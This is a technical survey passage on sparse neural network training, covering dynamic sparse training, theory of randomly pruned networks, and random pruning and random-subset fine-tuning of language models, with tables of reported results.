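Dynamic sparse training often starts with a random mask but changes it during training. At regular intervals, it removes some weak connections and adds the same number elsewhere, so the network stays sparse throughout. Sparse Evolutionary Training, from 2018, adds connections at random, while RigL adds the ones with the largest gradients.

In Gadhikar and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, RigL was about two percentage points more accurate than a fixed random mask. But according to Frankle and colleagues, RigL's inventors had to train for five times the usual number of epochs to match the accuracy of standard methods that prune a trained network.

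AC/DC reaches higher accuracy, but its dense phases take more computation. *AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the dense training with a step that needs less computation. Its method, ARC, begins with a dense warm-up and then trains with a fixed mask. Periodically, it adds the missing weights with the largest gradients, trains the enlarged network for several epochs and prunes it back by magnitude.

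The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 95% sparsity. Top-KAST makes predictions with a small set of weights but updates a larger set. The table gives training computation as a theoretical fraction of what dense training needs.

| Method | Accuracy | Training computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RigL | 69.70 | 13% |
| Top-KAST | 71.96 | 22% |
| ARC | 73.09 | 24% |
| AC/DC | 73.14 | 53% |

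ARC is 3.4 points more accurate than RigL but uses nearly twice the computation. It roughly matches AC/DC's accuracy with less than half of AC/DC's computation. On CIFAR-100, with 90% of a ResNet-18's weights removed, the best version of ARC reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for AC/DC and 72.7% for RigL.

Nittala and colleagues also recorded when the weights in AC/DC's final mask last changed sign. Most signs had settled by the end of the dense warm-up, and most of the later changes happened in dense phases. This fits the evidence from winning tickets that dense training helps a network find the right signs.

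ARC also outperformed AC/DC and RigL on a small language model, GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained from scratch at 80% sparsity. ARC's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 21.3, compared with 23.0 for AC/DC and 23.1 for RigL. Each figure comes from a single training run.

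## Why a random sparse network can learn well, and when it cannot

Random masks work best in large networks where each layer keeps a sensible share of its weights, and they fail when few weights remain. To explain this, theorists have studied what a randomly pruned network can compute and whether training can find the right weights. Most of their proofs cover fully connected networks, which are simpler than the ones in the experiments.

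### Enough connections survive by chance

Suppose a network needs a connection from neuron A to neuron B, and random pruning keeps each connection with probability p. If the network has k interchangeable copies of A, a connection from any of them will do. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 10% density, each candidate has a 10% chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is 65% with ten candidates and 99% with 44. Reaching 99% takes seven candidates at 50% density and 459 at 1% density.

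Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2023), in *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, built a theorem on this idea. They compare a dense target network with a wider, randomly pruned network that has one extra layer. With high probability, the random network can represent the target exactly if its layers are wider by a factor proportional to

1 / log(1 / (1 − p))

Here 1 − p is the sparsity, so the factor depends on the logarithm of the inverse sparsity. At low densities it is close to 1/p, and halving the density roughly doubles the required width. The proof works backwards from the output:

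1. Put q copies of each target neuron into the random network.
2. For each weight in the target, look at the connections from the q copies to the neuron that needs it. If at least one survives, give it the target's weight and set the others to zero.
3. All m weights between two layers succeed with probability (1 − (1 − p)^q)^m. Choose q large enough to bring this close to 1.
4. Move back one layer. Every copy needs its own incoming connections, so this layer has more requirements to meet.
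5. The inputs come in only one copy each, so use the extra layer to copy them.

Take a target with 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which has 1,280 weights between them. The theorem gives these widths for a 99.9% chance of success:

| Density | Copies of each hidden neuron | Width of the layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 22 | 2,816 |
| 10% | 141 | 18,048 |
| 5% | 288 | 36,864 |
| 1% | 1,469 | 188,032 |

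At 10% density, about 14 of the 141 candidates for each needed connection survive, and the construction uses only one. A random network should therefore tolerate further pruning. Gadhikar and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. They removed 70% of the weights at random, then used iterative magnitude pruning to reach 90% sparsity. Accuracy was between 93.2% and 93.7%, depending on the layer densities, compared with 93.4% when pruning started from the dense network.

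No construction can avoid the extra width entirely. If the target is a single neuron that takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input, a random network with one hidden layer can represent it only if every pixel keeps at least one connection. At 10% density, the network needs 107 hidden neurons for a 99% chance of that.

The theorem guarantees only that a pruned network can represent a much narrower target network, not everything its own dense version can. This explains why a random mask can match the dense network when a narrower network would have been enough for the task, but not otherwise. The theorem also requires far more width than is needed in practice, because copying an arbitrary network exactly is a much stricter requirement than classifying images well.

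### Slower training in very wide networks

The theorem lets us pick the weights by hand. A separate line of work looks at training, using the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, this is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the network's output for input x. In extremely wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, so its initial value determines how fast the network learns each pattern in the data.

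Yang and Wang (2022) proved in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Randomly Pruned Neural Networks* that random pruning multiplies the kernel of a very wide network by pᴸ, where p is the fraction of weights kept and L is the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers and half the weights removed, the factor is 1/8, so the pruned network learns the same patterns in the same order as the dense one, but eight times more slowly at the same learning rate. Dividing the surviving weights by √p removes the slowdown. At finite width the result is approximate, and the width needed to keep the error below a small limit is roughly proportional to 1/p. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a greatly widened ResNet-20 stayed within one percentage point of its dense version's accuracy with 86.6% of its weights removed at random.

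In *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2025) extended the kernel to other masks. They propose that as layers get wider, the masks from each pruning method approach a fixed pattern of connection probabilities. Random pruning gives a uniform pattern, while SNIP and SynFlow concentrate connections on some of the neurons. On MNIST, networks with SNIP or SynFlow masks reduced their training loss faster than randomly pruned networks over the first 200 steps. The hypothesis is based on experiments with layers of up to 2,000 neurons and has not yet been proved. Faster early training also doesn't necessarily lead to higher final accuracy, and at moderate sparsities, shuffling the SNIP and SynFlow masks within layers did not reduce it.

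Kernel theory is seriously limited, as Yang and Wang acknowledge, because it describes networks whose weights barely move and so leaves out the learning of new features. *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a two-layer network that does learn features. Each input contains a class signal in a single coordinate and random noise across d coordinates. After pruning, only about pm of the m neurons assigned to a class keep a connection to its signal. The proof requires p to be at least a constant times log(d)/m, so again enough of these connected neurons must remain.

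Above this threshold, the connected neurons receive the signal at full strength while the noise shrinks by a factor of √p, so the upper limit on the test error falls as pruning increases. At some much lower density, the training error still drops almost to zero, but the network memorizes noise and classifies new examples no better than guessing. The benefit depends on the signal occupying one coordinate. Yang and colleagues point out that pruning would weaken the signal as much as the noise if the signal were spread evenly over all coordinates.

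### Gradients early in training

The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the surviving weights' squared gradients. One small step reduces the error by about the learning rate times the square of this norm. For example, if two weights have gradients of 0.3 and −0.4, the norm is 0.5, and a step at a learning rate of 0.01 reduces the error by about 0.0025.

Liu and colleagues tracked the gradient norm while training randomly pruned networks. At 50% sparsity on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 had smaller gradients than its dense version early in training and ended up less accurate. In ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, the gaps in gradient norm and accuracy disappeared. On ImageNet, both gaps shrank as the sparsity of a Wide ResNet-50 fell from 85% to 60%.

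The gradient norm is a better guide to accuracy shortly after training starts, once it has dropped from its initial value and levelled off, than at initialization. A dense Wide ResNet-50 started with smaller gradients than a random network with SNIP densities but was clearly more accurate. The evidence is only a correlation across a few networks. Large networks may have both healthy gradients and high accuracy simply because they still have more weights than they need.

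*Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) changed the gradients by changing how the weights are initialized. Standard initialization sets the variance of the weights using the dense layer's number of inputs, which leaves signals too weak after pruning. The paper instead used a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of incoming connections each neuron keeps. A neuron that keeps 922 of 4,608 inputs then starts with weights that have a standard deviation of 0.047 instead of 0.021.

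This change raised a VGG-16's ImageNet accuracy from 51.8% to 62.5% with 80% of its weights removed. The dense network reached 69.3%. In a small MNIST network at 98% sparsity, accuracy rose from 11%, roughly chance, to 90%. The change had no effect on ResNet-50, because normalization layers and shortcuts already keep signals at a reasonable size. That probably explains why Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from a similar adjustment when they trained pruned networks from scratch.

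Even with normalization, sparse networks had weak gradients during early training. RigL, which moves connections to where the gradients are largest, increased the gradient norm at each update. With an 80% sparse ResNet-50, it reached 74.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 70.6% for a fixed random mask. As a control, Evci and colleagues made RigL add the connections with the smallest gradients instead. This did not increase the norm, but accuracy fell only to 73.8%, about three points above the fixed mask. Larger gradients can therefore explain only a small part of RigL's advantage here.

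Lottery tickets are an even clearer exception. Their gradients were about as weak as those of other sparse networks, yet they trained well. Evci and colleagues found that a ticket starts in a region of the error surface from which training leads back to the solution that magnitude pruning had found. On ImageNet, trained tickets ended up about five times closer to that solution than networks with the same mask and new starting weights. The tickets' predictions differed from that solution's on 9% of images, compared with 20% for the reinitialized networks. A ticket's starting weights therefore help it train despite being sparse, an advantage that a random mask with new weights lacks.

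### Representing a solution is not the same as finding it

A network can have the right connections and still fail to learn, as the one-neuron network did when its weights started with the wrong signs. In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in sparse ResNet-50s, which did much worse on ImageNet when trained from scratch than when pruned from a trained network. They drew a straight line from the initial weights to the solution that pruning had found. The error fell steadily along this line, but ordinary training didn't follow it and ended at a worse solution.

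From there, they could not find a path to the good solution along which the error kept falling while the removed weights stayed at zero. When they let those weights change along the way, they consistently found one. The search may have missed a path within the sparse network, but the result suggests that temporary connections can help training even if the final network doesn't need them. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) also conjectures that extra dimensions let training go around hills in the error surface.

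*On the Landscape of One-hidden-layer Sparse Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives conditions under which sparse linear networks have no bad valleys that could trap training. One condition is that the network has only one output, and another is that it has enough spare neurons for each pattern of connections in a sparse first layer. In simulations with randomly pruned five-layer linear networks, training then approached zero error. Nonlinear networks have no such general guarantee.

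Gadhikar and colleagues also proved that a wide enough random sparse network contains a subnetwork that approximates the target network without any weight training. The subnetwork approximates each target weight with a sum of random weights. For example, 0.7, −0.4 and 0.25 add up to 0.55, which could stand in for a target weight of 0.56. Although a suitable subset of weights exists, finding the best one is computationally hard, so in practice an algorithm searches for a good one by trial and adjustment. In a ResNet-18 with 80% of its weights randomly removed, such a search reached about 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below what trained sparse networks achieve.

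### Disconnected neurons and collapsed layers

At extreme sparsities, even the number of surviving weights is misleading, because some of them no longer affect the output. If a neuron loses all its outgoing connections, for example, the weights leading into it have no effect. *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) defines effective sparsity as the share of weights that have been removed or no longer have any effect.

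They found that removing 99% of the weights at random from LeNet, a 100-fold compression, gives an effective compression of about 1,000. A rough calculation shows why. LeNet has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs:

1. A neuron in the second hidden layer loses all ten outgoing connections with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. About ten of the 100 neurons still reach the output.
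2. A neuron in the first hidden layer has to connect to one of those ten. About 28 of the 300 do.
3. The network keeps about 2,660 weights, but most of them lead into the other 272 neurons. Only around 250 still matter.

SynFlow avoids this problem because it gives a disconnected weight a score of zero and removes it in the next round, so its actual compression matches the nominal 100-fold. On LeNet, SynFlow clearly beats random pruning when both keep the same number of weights, but the advantage disappears when both keep the same number of connected weights.

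Disconnected weights make little difference at moderate sparsities. Frankle and colleagues checked whether their shuffled masks had done well only because they left fewer weights disconnected. At the highest sparsity where a network could still match its dense version, shuffling changed the number of useful weights by at most 0.26%.

A worse failure is layer collapse, in which an entire layer loses its connections and no signal gets through. The table shows the accuracy that Gadhikar and colleagues reported for randomly pruned VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. "Balanced" gives every layer the same number of weights, and "pyramidal" lowers the density by a constant factor from each layer to the next. The last column shows results with RigL, which moves connections during training.

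| Layer densities | 90% removed | 99% removed | 99.5% removed | 99.9% removed | 99.9% removed, RigL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 93.2 | 89.3 | 85.9 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| ERK | 92.7 | 87.8 | 84.5 | 59.2 | 74.1 |
| Pyramidal | 92.9 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 10 | 9.8 |
| From SNIP | 93.2 | 26.3 | 10 | 10 | – |

Pyramidal densities are the best choice at 99.5% sparsity, but at 99.9% they reduce accuracy to chance. Gadhikar and colleagues suspect that the later layers collapse. Moving connections with RigL improves the balanced and ERK networks by 10 to 15 points but doesn't help the pyramidal one, perhaps because RigL keeps the number of connections in each layer fixed and so can't refill an empty layer.

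### What a good mask has to know about the data

Random pruning also falls behind at sparsities where every layer is still well connected. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, argue that a mask from a trained network stores information about the training data, which adds to what the remaining weights can store. They define an effective parameter count, which leaving out logarithmic factors is

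p_eff = (number of weights kept) + I(mask; data)

The second term is the mutual information, the number of bits that the data provide about the mask. It is zero for a random mask. A mask that keeps 100,000 of a million weights could hold up to about 469,000 bits, so this term could in principle add more to the count than the kept weights do.

Their theorem concerns a network that fits n training examples, each with d input values. If its training error is below the noise level by an amount ε, then its output must change with the input at a rate of at least about

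ε √(nd / p_eff)

somewhere. A network with a small p_eff can fit the data only by being very sensitive to small changes in the input, which probably makes it less reliable on new examples. Cutting p_eff to a hundredth makes the minimum sensitivity ten times as large. The result requires several assumptions:

- The inputs come from a mixture of truly high-dimensional distributions, in which any smooth function stays close to its average.
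- The labels contain some noise that the inputs cannot predict.
- The network fits the training data more closely than this noise should allow, so it has memorized some of it.
- The weights are bounded, and small changes to them cause only small changes in the output.

Image classifiers trained for many epochs usually meet the third condition. The theorem doesn't cover language models trained on each piece of text only once, because they don't meet this condition.

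Kumar and colleagues could not measure the mutual information in networks of realistic size, so they instead tested how much noisy data small networks could memorize. With equal numbers of weights, networks from iterative magnitude pruning memorized more than networks pruned at initialization. This fits the theory, but the masks may also have made the networks easier to train.

The argument also applies to trying out many masks. Picking the best of 500 random masks can give the chosen mask at most log₂ 500 (about nine) bits of information about the data. That may be why Farahani's search over roughly 500 masks brought no lasting benefit. Concrete Ticket Search uses the data to adjust every part of the mask, so its mask can store far more information.

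A high effective parameter count is necessary for a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee one. For example, a mask could encode the training set, which would raise the count without making the fit smoother. The count also doesn't determine accuracy. A randomly pruned ResNet-56 beats a dense ResNet-20 with about as many weights, although neither has a mask that carries information. The theorem also gives no usable sparsity limit, because nd for CIFAR-10 is about 154 million, more than the number of weights in most of the dense networks in these experiments.

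### Spare capacity and plasticity

A network has spare capacity if it has more neurons and connections than its task requires. Spare capacity makes a random mask likely to leave a usable connection, and it may also be why large networks keep healthy gradients after pruning. The same reasoning applies to a trained network that loses filters at random.

Suppose every useful feature has four filters that detect roughly the same thing. If 25% of the filters are removed at random, the chance that at least one of the four survives is 99.6%. It falls to 94% when half are removed, 68% at 75%, and 34% at 90%. When all four are gone, retraining has no copy left to strengthen. VGG-16's losses grew in a similar way. Real filters are not exact copies and the number four is arbitrary, so this is only an illustration.

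On this view, the plasticity that Mittal and colleagues described depends on how large a network is relative to its task, and the learning rate determines how much of that plasticity appears during retraining. A network should then tolerate less pruning on a harder task. Results from random pruning fit this prediction, since large ResNets tolerate less of it on ImageNet than much smaller ones do on CIFAR-10.

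## Random subsets of weights in pretrained language models

Experiments suggest that language models with billions of weights can't safely be pruned at random, at least without long retraining, even though their spare capacity might seem to protect them. Other studies report that changing a random 1% of a model's weights, or far less, is enough to teach it a task. The two findings are compatible because pruning removes the selected weights, while the other studies keep all the weights and change only the selected ones.

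Pruning the four trained weights from the earlier example, (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −0.5), with the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) sets the middle two to zero and leaves (0.8, 0, 0, −0.5). Masked training with the same mask keeps all four weights but changes only the first and last, so the result might be (0.82, −0.1, 0.3, −0.47). The frozen middle weights still contribute to every output.

### Deleting random heads and channels

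*LLM-Pruner* (2023) is an early language-model study with a random baseline. It removed about 20% of the weights from LLaMA models by deleting attention heads, which relate the words of a text to one another, and channels inside the layers. Its own score multiplies each weight by its gradient, much as SNIP does, and sums the products for each head or channel. Some of the pruned models were then briefly retrained to recover performance, with two passes over about 50,000 examples of instructions and answers. The retraining used LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small low-rank matrix to add to each weight matrix.

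The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 36%.

| Choice of what to remove | LLaMA-7B, no recovery | LLaMA-13B, no recovery | LLaMA-13B, after recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (unpruned) | 63.25 | 64.97 | – |
| Random | 52.69 | 57.09 | 59.78 |
| Smallest weights | 42.65 | 51.08 | 62.12 |
| Smallest gradient score | 56.69 | 61.79 | 64.02 |

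Before recovery, random pruning scores six to ten points higher than magnitude pruning but four or five points lower than pruning by gradient score. After three hours of recovery training on one GPU, random pruning scores lowest. The magnitude-pruned model regains most of what it lost, while the randomly pruned model regains less than three points and remains five below the original.

The location of the cuts also mattered. When *LLM-Pruner* removed channels that run through the whole LLaMA-13B, including its sensitive first and last layers, accuracy before recovery was only 50.3% even with the gradient score, seven points lower than with random removal.

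### Deleting random experts

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains parallel networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to the few experts it scores highest. Removing experts saves memory, and the router then chooses among those that remain.

*Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of choosing which experts to remove, with the same share removed from every layer and no retraining. The table includes REAP, which keeps the experts with the largest outputs after weighting by the router's scores. MATH-500 and GSM8K test mathematics, and LiveCodeBench and MBPP test programming.

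| Model | Experts removed | Test | Random | REAP | Unpruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | MATH-500 | 0.00 | 94.73 | 96.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | LiveCodeBench | 0.00 | 59.83 | 60.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | MATH-500 | 0.60 | 96.07 | 97.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | LiveCodeBench | 0.00 | 64.68 | 66.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50% | MATH-500 | 27.07 | 96.60 | 97.87 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 25% | LiveCodeBench | 22.39 | 64.18 | 65.30 |
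| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | GSM8K | 20.15 | 23.55 | 47.61 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | MBPP | 40.25 | 44.49 | 59.34 |

Both Qwen3 models lost all their measured programming ability when a random quarter of their experts were removed, while REAP kept them within two points of the originals. These models have 128 experts per layer and use eight for each token. If a random half are removed, a token loses four of its eight on average and keeps all eight in a given layer only about 0.3% of the time. GLM-4.5-Air also has one expert per layer that processes every token. Pruning left that expert in place, which may be why the model kept some ability.

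The careful methods had an advantage because they chose experts by running the model on its own correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems, and the test problems were of the same kind. REAP could therefore discard experts that mattered mainly for other subjects, while random selection had no way to identify them.

Choosing experts by a careful rule doesn't guarantee good performance either. In Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer, keeping the most frequently used ones gave 8.96% on GSM8K, less than half the score from keeping experts at random.

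Random removal looks much better in *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which repeated it with six random draws. The researchers used general text to select experts and tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, again without retraining. With a quarter of the experts removed, Qwen1.5-MoE averaged 64.5% under random removal and 66.2% under their method. The worst random draw reached only 60.4%, but another reached 66.9%, so a study using only that draw would have found random removal better than their method.

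The models also differed in ways the averages do not show. With the same share removed from DeepSeek-MoE, random selection averaged 56.8% (standard deviation 11.6 points), compared with 68.3% for the careful method. With three-quarters removed, random selection scored 40% to 42% on both models, barely above the 37.5% expected from guessing. Zeng and colleagues give no scores for the unpruned models, so their results compare the pruning methods with each other but not with the original models.

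### Why the choice of test matters

A model only has to rank a few given answers on a multiple-choice test, but it has to write a whole solution on a mathematics or programming test, where one bad token can ruin everything after it. If a damaged model made a fatal error on 0.1% of tokens, it would write a 1,000-token solution without a fatal error 37% of the time. If the rate were 1%, it would almost never do so.

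Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, measured how different abilities decline as Llama 3.1 8B loses heads and channels. They pruned by a gradient score and had no random baseline. With 30% removed, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and it had largely lost the ability to produce answers in a required format. Knowledge and reasoning scores fell more slowly and were still above half their original level with 50% removed. A pruned model that scores zero on written problems may therefore still have some of the relevant knowledge but be unable to give a coherent answer.

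### Whole layers and longer recovery

Deleting whole layers at random would be risky, because some layers matter much more than others. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) found 21 layers of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 that could each be removed alone with a perplexity increase of less than 0.5. Four layers picked at random would all come from those 21 only about one time in six.

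Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to the long retraining of the image experiments in *SlimQwen*. They compressed a mixture-of-experts model from 24 billion weights to 6 billion in several ways, then trained each version on 400 billion tokens. After this training, nine ways of pruning or merging experts scored between 68.7% and 69.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Scores on a programming test ranged more widely, from 48.0% to 55.3%, but no method was consistently best. The choice of experts therefore seems to matter less after long training, as the choice of filters did in VGG-16. This evidence is indirect because Tang and colleagues did not test random selection.

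The inherited weights clearly helped. In another experiment, an 80-billion-weight model was pruned to 23 billion weights and then trained on 120 billion tokens. It averaged 73.5% over eight tests, compared with 61.7% for the same architecture with new random weights and 82.7% for the original model. More training might narrow the gap, as *Small LLMs* found for structured pruning.

Random removal was about as good as most criteria in VGG-16, but not in language models that had little or no retraining. There it can beat a poor criterion, but it usually loses to a good one, sometimes by more than 90 points. None of these studies retrained a randomly pruned language model for long, so they don't show whether more retraining would close the gap.

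### Fine-tuning a random subset

Masked training starts from an intact model and gives very different results. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) trained a small, uniformly random subset of the weights in certain attention matrices and froze all the other weights in the model. They fine-tuned three sizes of the OPT language model on 11 tasks, with 1,000 training examples per task. The table shows the average scores.

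| Share of the model's weights trained | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

Larger models seem to need a smaller share of trainable weights, but the absolute numbers are similar. About 130,000 trainable weights is 0.1% of the smallest model, 0.01% of the middle one and 0.001% of the largest, and all three score within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning with that many. With about 13,000, the two smaller models fall 2 to 3.5 points short.

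More training data also requires more trainable weights. When Xu and Zhang trained OPT-1.3B on all 27,300 examples of a reading task, full fine-tuning scored 81.2%, while training a random 0.1% of the weights scored 80.1% and training a random 0.01% scored 74.5%. The positions of the weights also matter somewhat, since choosing whole columns of a weight matrix worked less well than scattering the same number of weights at random.

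Sparse masks worked only with very high learning rates. For one task on Llama2-7B, the best rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.05 for a mask that left 0.001% of the weights trainable. The rate has to be higher because each weight must move further when fewer can move. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 weights and has to rise by 1. If all of them can move, each needs to change by only 0.01, and a learning rate of 0.01 does this in one step. If only one can move, it has to change by 1, and the same rate closes just 1% of the gap per step. The single weight can safely use a rate 100 times higher, because no other weights are pushing the output in the same direction. Xu and Zhang proved a version of this for linear models, where masking flattens the error surface, and measured the same flattening in language models. A low rate can therefore make a random mask seem useless, just as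 it made heavily pruned networks seem impossible to recover.

### The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, tried random masks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This kind of training suits tasks where a program can check the answer:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The program gives each answer a reward R, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
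3. Each answer receives an advantage (R − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule limits how far each update can push the probabilities.

For example, if two of eight answers are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58.

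Earlier work had found that RLVR changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights even when all of them are trainable. Adewuyi and colleagues asked whether training a much smaller random subset, fixed in advance, would be enough. They randomly selected the same share of weights from every weight matrix or other block of weights. During training, they calculated gradients for all weights, then used a mask to zero the gradients outside the subset. This saves optimizer memory but does not reduce gradient computation.

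They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems, and another 0.5-billion-weight version on sorting names alphabetically. Training lasted 100 or 150 steps.

| Share trained | Weights trained, 0.5B | Weights trained, 1.5B | Learning rate, 0.5B | Learning rate, 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 500 million | 1.5 billion | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 4.9 million | 15 million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
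| 0.5% | 2.4 million | 7.7 million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 490,000 | 1.5 million | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.05% | 247,000 | 770,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 49,000 | 150,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.001% | 4,000 | 15,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Using five masks at each density, training between 1% and 0.05% of the weights matched, beat or fell slightly short of the accuracy of full training. Accuracy dropped sharply at 0.01%, and training collapsed when even fewer weights were trained. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that the limit is a fixed share of the weights, but their models differ in size only by a factor of three, which is too little to tell a fixed share from a fixed number. Training only the first or last layer did worse than training a random 1% of the weights.

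They also trained 20 different masks at 1% density, and nearly all did at least as well as full training. Any two of these masks shared about 0.5% of their combined positions, as expected by chance. That is still about 49,000 weights in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but training a mask that small fails, so the shared weights can't explain the success. They hypothesize that a pretrained model contains a great many subsets that are each sufficient for RLVR.

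A "ticket" here differs from a winning ticket in the lottery ticket hypothesis, where every weight outside the mask is zero. In this case those weights keep their pretrained values and do most of the computing, so the trained model is as large and as slow as before. The experiments show that a pretrained model needs only a small adjustment to learn one of these tasks, and that many different sets of weights can supply it. They are not evidence that anyone could remove the other 99% of the weights. To test that, researchers would have to set the frozen weights to zero before training.

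### Why many random subsets work

Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result by how little each RLVR step changes the model's behaviour. The KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved. For a small change Δ in the weights, it is approximately

½ Δᵀ F Δ

The Fisher matrix F describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to moving the weights in each direction. Suppose nearly all of this sensitivity lies in r directions, and each of those directions is spread over many weights rather than concentrated in a few. Then a random subset of far more than r weights can reproduce almost any useful step. The gradients of a 150-step run gave an estimate of about 44 for r.

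The argument is plausible, but the estimate supports it only weakly. A set of 150 gradients can't span more than 150 directions, however many the task needs. The theory also predicts that training needs only somewhat more than r trainable weights, but training with 49,000 failed. Adewuyi and colleagues assume, without verifying it, that the directions are spread evenly over the weights. Limits on each RLVR step can't fully explain why random masks work, because the masks also work in ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such limits.

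They expect larger models to behave the same way, but acknowledge that harder and longer tasks may need more trainable weights. Training collapsed more often with random masks than without them. They did not measure whether the models lost other skills.

### Random masks in sparse adapters

In *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, Retault and Berreby (2025) measured forgetting. A sparse adapter is a set of changes to some of a frozen model's weights. They used one to teach SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, to recognise handwritten digits encoded as rows of numbers. The model began at chance level on this task.

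To find a mask, Retault and Berreby applied a version of iterative magnitude pruning, the method used to find winning tickets, to a full set of changes. The final mask covered 3.46% of the trainable weights, and a random mask of the same size served as the control. The model also learned the task with the random mask. The selected mask gave higher accuracy in early rounds, when it was still larger, but by the fourth round the two were almost equally accurate. They caused similar forgetting on tests of common sense and school mathematics, though each test was run only once.

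Selecting weights can still work better than choosing them at random. Retault and Berreby cite an earlier method, RoSA, for which a random mask beat LoRA on mathematical reasoning, but a mask based on full fine-tuning did better still.
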